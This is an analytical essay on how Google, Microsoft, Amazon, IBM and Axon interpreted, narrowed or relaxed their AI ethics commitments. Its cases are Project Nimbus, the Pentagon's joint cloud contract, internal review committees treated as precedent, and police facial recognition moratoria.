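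An internal report in January 2021 said Google would have "very limited visibility" into what its customers did and could not restrict the services or information that the military and Shin Bet moved to its cloud, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). The report warned that Google's services might facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and recommended seeking additional assurances. A later internal report noted that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

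Google had also hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to examine the deal. The consultancy proposed that Google withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, check how customers were using the services, and write the AI Principles into the contract. Deccan Herald's *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a syndicated New York Times article, reports that Google had withheld AI from sensitive customers in other countries. Google did not do so in Israel, and the Israeli government did not put the principles in the contract.

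Under these proposals, Google could have distinguished Nimbus from JEDI by selling the defence ministry storage and office software while withholding the tools most likely to be used for surveillance or targeting. Insisting on this might have lost Google the whole contract. It expected about $525 million from the defence ministry between 2021 and 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of Israel's central government.

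Sources disagree about whether Google can cut off an Israeli customer. The documents described by The New York Times indicate that Israel accepted Google's right to suspend customers who violated its terms of service or acceptable use policy. But when reporters asked an Israeli finance ministry lawyer in 2021 whether Google could ever end its service to the government, he replied that under the tender "the answer is no". In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published an investigation based on leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. They reported that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if Israel breaches their terms of service, and sets heavy financial penalties if they do. A final contract is better evidence of what the parties agreed than a company's internal account,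 though Google has declined to say which demands it accepted.

The leaked documents also describe a secret signal to Israel for use if a foreign court ordered Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and barred the company from telling Israel. The company would pay the Israeli government a sum based on the foreign country's dialling code, so an order from the United States (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels. Google said it was "false" to imply that it was involved in anything illegal, and Israel's finance ministry called the suggestion that it made companies break the law "baseless".

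Nimbus reversed the position Google had taken on JEDI in 2018, when it said it would not bid partly because it could not be sure how a military customer would use its services. Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021 even though its own staff reported the same problem. Nimbus had two suppliers, but this did not resolve Black's objection because the customer chose Google's share of the work. In its public statements, Google defended Nimbus by describing the kind of service it was selling and did not argue that the facts differed from JEDI. It did not change the wording of the 2018 principles but read them as covering less, so Nimbus is best described as a narrowing.

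### The Pentagon's joint cloud contract

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which would have several suppliers. This time Google wanted to take part. According to GovConWire, Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene, wrote that the department might use the contract to store personnel and medical records or analyse recruitment. He promised that Google would follow the processes it had developed around its AI Principles.

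TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally* reported that more than 1,000 employees wanted management to explain how the new contract differed from JEDI. Kurian had already told a staff meeting in November 2021 that Google could do much of the work without conflicting with its principles, and that its governance processes would determine which projects it took. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share up to $9 billion of work (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*).

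Google's decision to bid was the closest it came in these years to distinguishing a precedent as a court would. Black had said in 2018 that Google would have offered to do part of JEDI if there had been several suppliers. The Pentagon then made that change, and Google bid. Google had therefore distinguished between single-supplier and multi-supplier contracts before it made the bid.

The change also bears on the original objection, as Lamond would require. With four companies able to do the work, Google can turn down a particular task without leaving the Pentagon with no cloud provider. But this helps only if Google turns down tasks that conflict with its principles, and the internal review committees that made those judgments did not publish them. Kurian's examples, personnel and medical records, were the easy cases, while the contract's name and the Pentagon's plans for it suggested combat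 uses.

### Are general-purpose services weapons work?

For both Nimbus and the joint cloud contract, Google relied on the distinction between selling ordinary computing services and building weapons. This distinction has considerable merit. A defence ministry uses the same databases, video calls and spreadsheets as a hospital, and a company doesn't design missiles by selling an army the spreadsheet it uses to count them. Under its principles, Google would consider whether a technology was a general-purpose tool or a custom solution, and whether it was unique or widely available. Amazon would sell Israel much the same services if Google did not. Cloud customers also expect privacy, and a company that inspected their files for weapons work would lose hospitals and banks as well as armies. On the day Google published the principles, Greene had warned that the company could not control "all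 downstream uses" of its technology.

Google defends Nimbus in the same way. It says the contract is for work by government ministries on its commercial cloud, and does not target "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". At a staff meeting in October 2024, Walker told employees that everything on the public cloud is subject to Google's acceptable use policy and terms of service.

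Critics can point out that Google's own text made the general-purpose factor only something to weigh, not an exception to the four exclusions, one of which covers a technology's implementation as well as its purpose. Some Nimbus tools are also less neutral than a spreadsheet. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, recounts that The Intercept obtained training materials in 2022 showing that the tools available to Israeli ministries included face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis".

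The terms of the deal are a bigger problem for Google. Walker's assurance depends on Google's ordinary rules applying, but an Israeli government overview of the contract states that "Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". The finance ministry calls those terms confidential. A separate document on the Nimbus marketplace for other companies' software rules out any restrictions, including rules on permitted use. Even Google's acceptable use policy may offer little protection. An internal report rated the risk of Israel violating it as "relatively low" because the government was unlikely to post harmful content. That judgment is sensible for a policy written for viruses and illegal images, but it has little to do with surveillance.

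Google also planned a data centre tailored to Israel and a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company and take part in drills with security agencies. According to an internal report, Google Cloud had no such arrangement with any other country. Israel's state-owned arms maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, buys cloud services through Nimbus. Google can still say that it is not building weapons for such a customer, but the word "directed" in its public defence describes what the contract is intended for, and the contract lets the customer do much more than that.

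The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that a company with this many warnings cannot wait for definitive proof of abuse, and calls doing so "willful blindness". Google says that it has been clear about the contract and that "Nothing has changed". In 2025, the board of its parent company, Alphabet, recommended that shareholders reject an independent audit of how customers' surveillance and military uses affect human rights. The board cited the AI Principles among its existing safeguards, a few months after Google had removed their bans on weapons and surveillance.

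Employees who objected to Nimbus had less success than those who objected to Maven. After sit-ins at two offices in April 2024, police arrested nine protesters and Google fired around 50 workers. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Nimbus and Google's new classified agreement with the Pentagon. She spoke out despite a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce such clauses against former employees who criticised it.

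### What Israel has done with the cloud

Evidence about actual use has come out slowly, and some of it concerns Amazon, Google's partner. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move its intercepted Palestinian phone calls to Amazon after Microsoft blocked access to its cloud in September 2025. In November 2026, Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reported that, according to further documents obtained by The Guardian, the Israeli army had put 3.5 million photographs on Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition. These documents are about Amazon's servers, but they make it harder to treat storage as inherently harmless.

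The most specific allegation about Google, involving drone video, comes from a whistleblower complaint described in The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). According to documents in the complaint, someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google's cloud support staff in July 2024 for help making Gemini more reliable at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial footage. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company. Google staff made suggestions and ran tests, the documents say. The complaint, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2025, alleges that Google misled investors by breaking principles it had cited in its official filings. It links the work to Gaza without offering specific evidence.

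Google denies any breach. It says it gave standard help-desk information to an account that spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The Post notes that Google's video analysis service costs 15 cents a minute after 1,000 free minutes. At that price, $200 buys about 22 more hours of footage. The comparison is rough because the request concerned Gemini, not that service, but 22 hours is enough to test a tool and far too little to monitor a territory continuously.

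The task, finding military objects in aerial video, was much the same as Maven's, but Google was now answering a support request about a general product rather than building a custom system. Google's reply relied on how little the customer had used its AI, whereas in 2018 its representative had said that Maven came too close because of the kind of work involved.

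## Internal review committees and their unpublished case law, 2018 to 2023

Thomas Kurian cited Google's governance processes when he defended the joint cloud contract. Those processes ran through internal committees that Google had been setting up since 2018 to apply its AI Principles. Google has compared the committees' work to case law, and Microsoft also refers to precedent when describing its own reviews. Both companies have explained their procedures in some detail but disclosed only a handful of decisions.

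### How Google reviews a project

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, divides a review into four stages. At intake, any team can ask for advice, and reviewers look through upcoming research papers and product ideas. Reviewers identify which principles apply. During analysis, they estimate the scale of the technology's possible benefits and harms, and consult specialists in privacy, security and fairness. They also look at earlier decisions: "Similar to a case law process, they apply precedents". Google gives its approach to facial recognition as an example.

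The reviewers then decide whether Google should pursue the project. If the answer could affect several products, a council of senior executives decides instead. Google says a decision "can become a new precedent". It names text-to-speech and Cloud AI Hub, a catalogue of AI components, as projects it reviewed, but doesn't give the outcomes. In the last stage, adjustment, reviewers recommend tests, such as checking a model for unfair bias, and propose changes to reduce the harm. They may also consult outside advisers, such as human rights experts.

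Google notes at the top of the page that "each review is unique", which courts could also say of their cases. A precedent constrains the next reviewer only if some of the differences between two projects don't matter, and Google's summary doesn't include a method for deciding which ones.

### A hierarchy of committees

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes three levels of review. Specialists inside each product team form the lowest level. A central Responsible Innovation team and separate committees for parts of the business, such as cloud computing and health, form the second. The highest is the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives that handles "the most complex and precedent-setting cases" and makes policies that cover several product areas.

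A ruling by Google's council can bind the committees below it, much as a higher court binds a lower one. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report carried by Euronews, describes an example. In 2020, the council held back new services that read people's emotions, partly because facial cues are associated with different feelings in different cultures. The next year, a Google Cloud committee known as Iced Tea put under review a product, released in 2015, that sorts photos of people by four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The council's ruling concerned new services, so the committee applied the council's reasoning to a product the ruling did not cover.

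The council also ruled in 2021 that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch such a model without a full AI Principles review. By the end of 2022, the conversational model LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews, and in 2023 Google reported that it reviewed all its generative AI projects. The council's decision therefore seems to have lasted, though it required only a review and left the result open.

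### The general-purpose facial recognition service

In 2018, Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service, which customers could have built into any software. The council agreed that Google should first work through "important technology and policy questions" and advised the team to focus on narrower products. Google described the choice as hard because it meant giving up possible business.

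Several years later, Google Cloud released a service that recognises celebrities. Google described it as "highly constrained and specifically designed", and wrote that the team had drawn on the council's 2018 decision and obtained the council's approval. This comes close to how a court distinguishes a precedent. The council had objected to a service that customers could use for anything, which the celebrity service did not allow.

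The 2018 decision is less useful for predicting how Google would handle a general-purpose service today. The council did not publish its list of questions, so outsiders cannot tell when Google has worked through them.

### Lending

Google's decisions on lending are better documented. The company had noted since 2017 that software for judging borrowers might treat some groups unfairly. In 2019, Google Cloud's product committee considered a creditworthiness product and concluded that, with the technology and data then available, it could disadvantage people because of their gender or race, contrary to Google's principle against unfair bias. The committee reconsidered in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

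A second committee, called Lemonaid, reviewed custom projects for individual customers. In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google to help it decide whom to lend to. Euronews reports that Google Cloud expected the market for such work to grow to billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it. The committee nevertheless voted unanimously against the project in October, because a system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination. It then adopted a policy of skipping all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem.

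In this case, a general rule grew out of particular decisions, as in common law. Google wrote that the lessons of several years "built on each other". Unlike the JEDI decision, the refusals also clearly cost the company business. Once the policy was in force, a sales team with a promising lending customer could no longer ask the committee to consider that customer's project individually.

Google reported that in 2020 the deal committee decided against "many" of the custom lending projects put to it, which suggests that it let others proceed. Google did not describe the projects that went ahead, although they would also count as precedents.

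Accounts also differ on who sat on the committee. Google described four senior executives who all had to agree, while Euronews reported about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. The membership may have changed between the vote and Google's report, or the larger number may include people who advised the four.

### Provisional refusals

Google's refusals on facial recognition and lending were provisional. It would not sell general-purpose facial recognition "before" answering certain questions, and it would not work on lending "until" it could manage the risk of bias. Lemonaid told the sales team that Google hoped to develop credit applications someday, but added, "Until that time, we are not in a position to deploy solutions." The weapons exclusion in the AI Principles had no such condition. A provisional refusal can still constrain a company if the condition is clear and someone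 checks whether the company has met it.

Google later relaxed one of these refusals. According to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), Google at first blocked its image generators Parti and Imagen from depicting people at all, even in internal tests. Reviewers feared deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), pornography, violent images and harmful stereotypes. Staff who tried the models were disappointed, especially because similar models from other companies could generate people. Google's researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and tested whether an existing classifier could identify the photorealistic ones. It worked well, so Google allowed pictures of people without photorealistic faces.

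Google still kept Imagen from the public that year. The model tended to generate people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting different professions. By the following year, Google had agreed to make photorealistic images of people available, subject to strict testing, classifiers and filters. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) explains that reviewers had weighed deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators.

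The first relaxation had a proper justification. Competition may have prompted the researchers to look for a way around the rule, but the classifier test was new evidence that Google could reduce the risk of deepfakes. The second is harder to defend by Lamond's standard, because the benefit to small businesses was not new. Google could cite better safeguards, but its brief account of the decision includes no evidence of how much they had improved.

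### Interpreting the surveillance exclusion

In 2022, Google also tried to work out what its ban on surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" meant. Its central team began testing guidelines based on outside research and "our growing library of cases". It worked with Business for Social Responsibility, the consultancy that had examined Project Nimbus. Google concluded that acceptable surveillance had to meet at least four requirements from human rights practice: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality.

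A reviewer using the guidelines would look first at the kind of surveillance, including whether it was targeted or indiscriminate and whether it took place at home, at work or in public, and then at whether the user was an individual, a company or part of a government. Finally, they would look for safeguards, such as a contract that required the customer to blur faces, or an independent organisation that tracked how the customer used the technology.

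The guidelines partly address Peter Asaro's 2018 complaint that the norms on surveillance were contested, because a reviewer can at least ask whether a project is necessary and proportionate. But they soften the exclusion, since a project that looks like prohibited surveillance may become acceptable with enough safeguards, and Google decides what is enough. Google also observed that governments sometimes look to the private sector for precedents. To the extent that they do, the accepted norms a company promises to follow come partly from its own industry.

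Google said the guidelines played a pivotal part in its review of Dynamic World, which uses satellite images to map land use. That was an easy case, and Nimbus would have been much harder. One safeguard in the guidelines is checking that customers use the technology as intended. Google could hardly have done that for Nimbus, because it expected to see little of what its Israeli customers did.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

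Microsoft's equivalent is the Sensitive Uses program. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper, dates it to 2018, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* to 2017. Since 2019, the company's Office of Responsible AI has run it. Employees must report an AI project if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a "consequential impact" on someone's legal status or life opportunities
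- risk significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

Microsoft's example for the human rights trigger is a camera system in a public space that could restrict the right to assemble.

After a report, specialists review the project with its developers and set requirements beyond Microsoft's general rules. They refer novel or especially high-impact projects to a panel with members from fields such as engineering, law and human rights. Microsoft's training material on the process, *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, describes a further referral to the company's most senior executives, who make the final decision on novel, high-impact cases.

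The triggers are broad enough to cover many military and surveillance projects, but they apply only when Microsoft staff help develop or deploy an AI system. The reviewers might therefore never see a case in which a defence ministry rented storage and built its own tools for searching phone calls.

In a post about its responsible AI program, Microsoft (2021) explained that it reviews individual cases as well as writing rules because it believed no "exhaustive set of pre-defined rules" could cover every consideration. Reviews helped staff through the "grey areas" and sometimes led to new red lines. The post gave the example of a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body cameras and patrol-car cameras. According to Claims Journal (2019), Microsoft refused because the technology would misidentify women and minorities more often. Microsoft drew this line by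 deciding a case, whereas Google had started with a published list of exclusions and then had to interpret it.

Microsoft also wrote that a review includes "a deliberation when there is no existing precedent to draw upon". This implies that reviewers can skip the deliberation when a precedent exists. A precedent may be only a shortcut, since Microsoft has not claimed that reviewers follow precedents they have come to doubt.

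Some questions no longer need a case-by-case review. Microsoft told the OECD that it keeps a separate category of "restricted uses", which its Office of Responsible AI defines and periodically updates (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Microsoft's 2022 rules for engineering teams ended the use of tools that infer a person's emotional state, gender or age from their face, according to IAPP's *Microsoft unveils framework for responsible AI*. Google's council had held back new emotion-reading services two years earlier, and Microsoft may have been persuaded by that decision or reached the same view independently.

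Microsoft's caseload has grown quickly. It counted more than 200 reviews between July 2019 and January 2021, and more than 600 by May 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* puts the total at over 1,900 submissions, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026. These totals combine approvals and refusals. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had "even declined opportunities" after some reviews, which suggests that it rarely did.

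### Voice imitation and fever detection

Reuters also reported that Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel spent more than two years debating software the company had developed to reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. The software might restore speech to people who had lost it, or help someone fake a politician's words. The panel consulted Brad Smith, the company's president, before approving a full release in February 2021. Microsoft had to verify that the person whose voice a customer wanted to copy had consented, and trained staff had to approve each purchase. By 2023, customers also had to apply for access and state their purpose, and the company was promoting the service to people at risk of losing their voices. Microsoft never rejected the technology outright, but delayed its release while it worked out the conditions of sale.

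Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's AI ethics board, a group of about 20 department leaders, turned down a customer who wanted a facial recognition system to spot fevers and face coverings. The board thought manual checks would be good enough and less intrusive, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database. Euronews reports that IBM announced the end of its facial recognition service six months later. The board's reasoning could count against facial recognition wherever a simpler check would do, but IBM had few chances to apply it after withdrawing from the business.

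Reuters learned of these decisions by interviewing the companies' heads of AI ethics, who had reason to choose cases that reflected well on their committees. The interviews show that the committees sometimes overruled a sales team, but they are poor evidence of how often that happened or of what the committees approved.

### Could these decisions bind?

Google and Microsoft come closer to meeting the condition on recording facts than any of the other four conditions for binding precedent. Google has a library of cases, and Microsoft's reviewers work from written impact assessments. Google's reviewers also refer to fictional scenarios that employees write during an ethics fellowship. These may help reviewers think ahead, but courts don't treat invented cases as precedents, because nobody had to argue them or bear the consequences.

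The reasons behind the decisions vary in quality. Google's reason for refusing lending work was specific enough for another committee to apply, unlike its reason for withholding facial recognition. Microsoft's requirements may be hard to apply to other projects. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the cases as "fact-intensive" and in need of bespoke guidance.

Neither company has an independent decision-maker. Google's council consists of executives, including some from the business side, and Google said it weighed business opportunities against ethical risks. All four members of the deal committee must agree, which gives some protection because one doubtful member can prevent approval, but the question may then go to those executives. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that transparent and independent company committees might work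 better than any other solution, but said "I don't think it's realistic". The committees can, however, see confidential plans and stop a product before it has customers, which an outside regulator would find difficult.

The people with the most reason to cite a past refusal, such as a rejected borrower or someone a camera has misidentified, have no part in the process and cannot read the decisions. A product team seeking approval, by contrast, can point to a similar project that went ahead. Microsoft requires employees to report sensitive projects and has recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. These measures help employees raise objections but don't entitle them to a decision consistent with earlier ones.

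Google disclosed that it had relaxed its rule on images of people, and it presented each relaxation as progress in managing risk. In 2023 it did not explain why the earlier restriction had been wrong or no longer applied.

### The committees after reorganisation

In 2022, Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. In 2023, it began integrating AI reviews into its company-wide risk management system. It more than doubled the number of AI Principles reviews that year, to over 500. The change probably brought more products under review and made the records more uniform.

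Google's risk framework, updated in 2022, fits poorly with red lines. It multiplies the size of a harm by its likelihood and frequency, and reviewers also consider the harm of not launching a product. A red line is supposed to rule out a use even when that calculation favours it. Google reported in 2022 that reviewers cleared most projects for launch if teams applied their suggestions. In 2023, it described cataloguing common risks of generative AI and their usual remedies. Such a catalogue helps teams fix products but does not record why Google turned down a past one.

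When Google replaced its AI Principles in February 2025, it removed the surveillance exclusion that its reviewers had spent 2022 interpreting and that their guidelines were based on. The reviewers could still ask whether a project was necessary and proportionate, but no longer as a way of applying that exclusion.

*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported in March 2023 that Microsoft was reducing its ethics staff as it raced to develop AI. The company's Sensitive Uses program continued its reviews and received 300 submissions that year. In the year to June 2026, more than 30 percent of its cases involved AI agents and similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30 percent were systems built for particular customers.

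Microsoft still publishes selected case studies, including one on how a team took a product with memory through Sensitive Uses review. Earlier ones covered a voice feature for its Copilot assistant and a tool that drafts summaries of radiologists' findings. Microsoft released both after adding safeguards. The radiology tool, for example, stays off until a radiologist asks for a draft, and the draft cannot enter a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. Another team could use these studies to design a product that would pass review. Microsoft cited the same California police department as its example of a refusal in both 2021 and 2023.

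## Facial recognition for police, refused and reconsidered, 2018 to 2026

The California police department that Microsoft turned away wanted facial recognition. In 2019 and 2020, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Axon, the leading US supplier of police body cameras, all declined to sell police some form of the technology. Each left open the possibility of selling it later. Amazon set an end date for its refusal, Microsoft was waiting for a law, IBM gave up only "general purpose" software, and Axon acted on advice that the technology was not yet reliable enough.

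Facial recognition covers several techniques, and some later disputes depended on which one a company had given up. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* distinguishes three of them. Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face, and re-identification finds each point in a video where the same face reappears. Face matching, the technique that worries civil liberties groups most, identifies a person by comparing their face with photographs in a database.

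### Microsoft waits for a national law

In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the California department's request: "Anytime they pulled anyone over, they wanted to run a face scan", according to Claims Journal. The department would have checked each face against a database of suspects. Microsoft said it expected errors because the AI had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. Smith recalled that the company told the department "this technology is not your answer".

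In the same talk, Smith said that Microsoft had agreed to supply facial recognition to an American prison, a limited setting where the company expected the technology to improve safety. Microsoft had refused to equip street patrols but was willing to serve other parts of law enforcement. Better training data could also weaken its stated reason for the refusal.

In June 2020, during US protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith announced a much broader refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) quotes him: "we will not sell facial recognition to police departments in the U.S." The refusal would last until the country had "a national law in place grounded in human rights that will govern this technology". Microsoft had no US police customers for this software at the time, so it gave up only future sales.

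Smith's condition requires Congress to pass a law grounded in human rights, and somebody must judge whether a law meets that standard. His promise covered only U.S. police departments. It did not mention foreign police or prisons, and it is unclear whether "police departments" includes a federal agency such as the FBI.

Microsoft then wrote the promise into the product terms for Azure, its cloud service. The terms forbid customers to use its facial recognition services "by or for, a police department in the United States", and a violation can lead to immediate suspension. The words "or for" extend the ban to contractors, through which police often buy technology. The clause was still in the terms in September 2026. It does not mention a national law, so if Congress passed one, Microsoft would still have to amend its terms before it could sell to police.

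Microsoft's *Transparency note* for its face service later worded the condition slightly differently, as "strong regulation, grounded in human rights", without the word "national". Several US states have passed their own limits on police use of facial recognition. Those laws could not end the refusal under Smith's wording, but under the later wording Microsoft could argue that a strong state law was enough, at least in that state. It has kept the ban nationwide. Customers setting up the face service must also agree in the Azure portal that it will not be used by or for a US police department.

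Microsoft later extended the restrictions to newer products. In May 2024, it revised its rules for the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* notes that the previous version had prohibited any user from identifying people by their faces. The revised rules specifically named US police and, according to Quartz, also prohibited "any law enforcement globally" from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

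In 2025, Microsoft merged several sets of rules into one code of conduct for its AI services. The April 2025 version bans facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". The added words "state or local" appear to leave out the FBI and other federal agencies. The code's general ban on identifying people by their faces would still apply to those agencies, but Microsoft can approve exceptions to it.

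The code also keeps the worldwide ban on real-time facial recognition on mobile police cameras. It gives the example of patrol officers using body-worn or dash-mounted cameras to look for "individuals present in a database of suspects or prior inmates". This closely resembles the California request, though Microsoft's lawyers may not have had that case in mind. The company had first refused the product to one department and now refused it to every police force in the world.

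Microsoft turned down the California department because of inaccuracy, so a more accurate system would have been a reason to reconsider. The similar but wider ban on patrol cameras has no accuracy condition, and a new US law would not lift it.

### Amazon's one-year moratorium

Amazon announced its refusal on June 10, 2020, the day before Microsoft. "We’re implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon’s facial recognition technology", the company wrote in a statement reproduced in Input's *Amazon has placed a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Amazon would still let the child protection group Thorn and similar organisations use Rekognition, its service for analysing images and video, to help find trafficking victims and missing children.

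Amazon said it hoped its one-year moratorium "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Unlike Microsoft, it did not make its return to the police market depend on those rules, so the moratorium would end in June 2021 even if Congress did nothing. Advocacy groups called it a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). But Amazon did give up something that Microsoft did not, because police were already using Rekognition, including a sheriff's office in Oregon that compared surveillance images with its mug shots.

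Amazon had not answered questions about whether "police" included federal agents, according to an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News.

Congress passed no such law in the following year. On May 18, 2021, a few weeks before the moratorium was due to expire, Amazon extended it indefinitely. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the decision and said that the threats from police use of the technology "are identical today", according to ACLU of Washington (2021). This is an argument from precedent, that Amazon had no good reason to decide differently if nothing relevant had changed since it first refused.

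The extension also means that police access will not resume if Amazon does nothing, as it would have under the original moratorium. The refusal now continues until somebody at Amazon decides to end it, and that person has to defend the change. But Amazon no longer has a date on which it must explain itself, so it can avoid telling the public what it is waiting for.

The question about federal agencies came up again in January 2024, when the news site FedScoop found an FBI project using Rekognition in the Justice Department's public inventory of AI uses. The entry described an early-stage project to search lawfully acquired images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the moratorium, which it said applied to police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. It added that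 many of Rekognition's functions did not involve comparing faces, and that nothing in the entry showed that the FBI was violating the moratorium.

Amazon had a fair point about the functions, because software that detects a rifle in a photograph is not facial recognition, and Amazon had never promised to withhold it. The phrase "other identifying information" could include faces, but it could equally mean a number plate or a name on a uniform.

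Amazon's description of the moratorium is harder to reconcile with its 2020 announcement. The announcement covered police use of Amazon's "facial recognition technology". The later description covered only one feature, and only when police departments used it in criminal investigations. A police force that matched faces at the entrance to a stadium, without investigating any crime, would have broken the moratorium as first announced but might comply with the later version. Amazon narrowed the moratorium in this reply while denying that it had changed anything. It also did not say whether the FBI counted as a police department.

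### IBM and "general purpose" software

IBM had moved first, on June 8, 2020. In a letter to members of Congress about racial justice, chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He added that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development* reproduces both passages.

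Krishna limited his statement to "general purpose" products, a term he did not define. He also called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition, so he had not concluded that they never should. According to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, IBM would keep supporting its existing facial recognition customers. Many readers still took the announcement as a complete exit. The Notre Dame centre wrote that IBM had halted all development of facial recognition. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* reprinted a headline in which IBM was giving up research as well. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest step yet by a big technology company.

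In August 2023, The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office to build a platform for matching biometric data. The platform would start with fingerprints and later add face matching, first for immigration officials and then for police.

IBM said its Home Office contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. The company still offered no general-purpose facial recognition, and it did not support using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The platform would help officials identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. It could not take in video, which systems that pick faces out of a crowd normally need.

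This answers both parts of Krishna's letter, because a system built for one ministry is not a general-purpose product, and checking a suspect's photograph is very different from scanning a crowd. There is also a sensible reason to treat the two kinds of product differently, which is that a company selling face matching as a standard product cannot know who will use it or why, while a company building a system for one customer can leave out dangerous features, as IBM said it had done with video.

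In September 2020, however, IBM had drawn the line at "one-to-many" systems, which compare one face with many stored faces. It urged the US Commerce Department to restrict their export, describing them as the type of facial recognition most likely to serve mass surveillance, racial profiling and other human rights violations. The Home Office platform would do one-to-many matching. IBM could argue that not every use of such a technology is abusive, but in 2020 it did not suggest that excluding video would remove the danger.

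IBM considered the contract outside its refusal because it was building a custom system for a government, whereas Google's 2018 principles had counted custom work against a project.

IBM could sign the contract without reversing its 2020 decision because it read "general purpose" literally. Much of the press had understood the letter as a withdrawal from the whole field. Krishna had not made the narrower meaning clear in the letter, and IBM was praised for three years for a full withdrawal.

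### Axon's ethics board and the body camera

Axon, which makes the Taser stun weapon, had an outside ethics board of 11 experts in fields such as AI, policing and civil liberties. In June 2019, after a year of meetings and research, the board concluded that face recognition was "not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body-worn cameras". The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* adds that the board was particularly concerned about unequal performance across races, ethnicities and genders. The board asked Axon not to proceed with developing face matching products, and Axon agreed.

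The board had asked Axon not to develop face matching products for its body cameras. Axon publicly promised only that it "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). That promise left it free to continue research.

The board also set conditions that better software could not satisfy. It would not endorse a system that "can be completely customized by the user", according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. It also wanted any jurisdiction to hold an open and democratic debate before adopting the technology.

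In 2022, Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, and most of the board resigned in protest. An Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado gives the number of resignations as eight, including that of the chair, Barry Friedman, while Malwarebytes reports nine. Axon put the drone on hold. The dispute was not about facial recognition, but Axon lost the advisers who had set the conditions for that technology's return and were well placed to judge whether the company had met them.

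Axon returned to face matching in December 2025 with a trial by the police in Edmonton, Canada. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, its chief executive, Rick Smith (2025), described the 2019 decision as a pause, meaning "not yet". He wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", that rules for overseeing it were clearer and that police kept asking for it. He described the trial as early-stage research and "not a launch".

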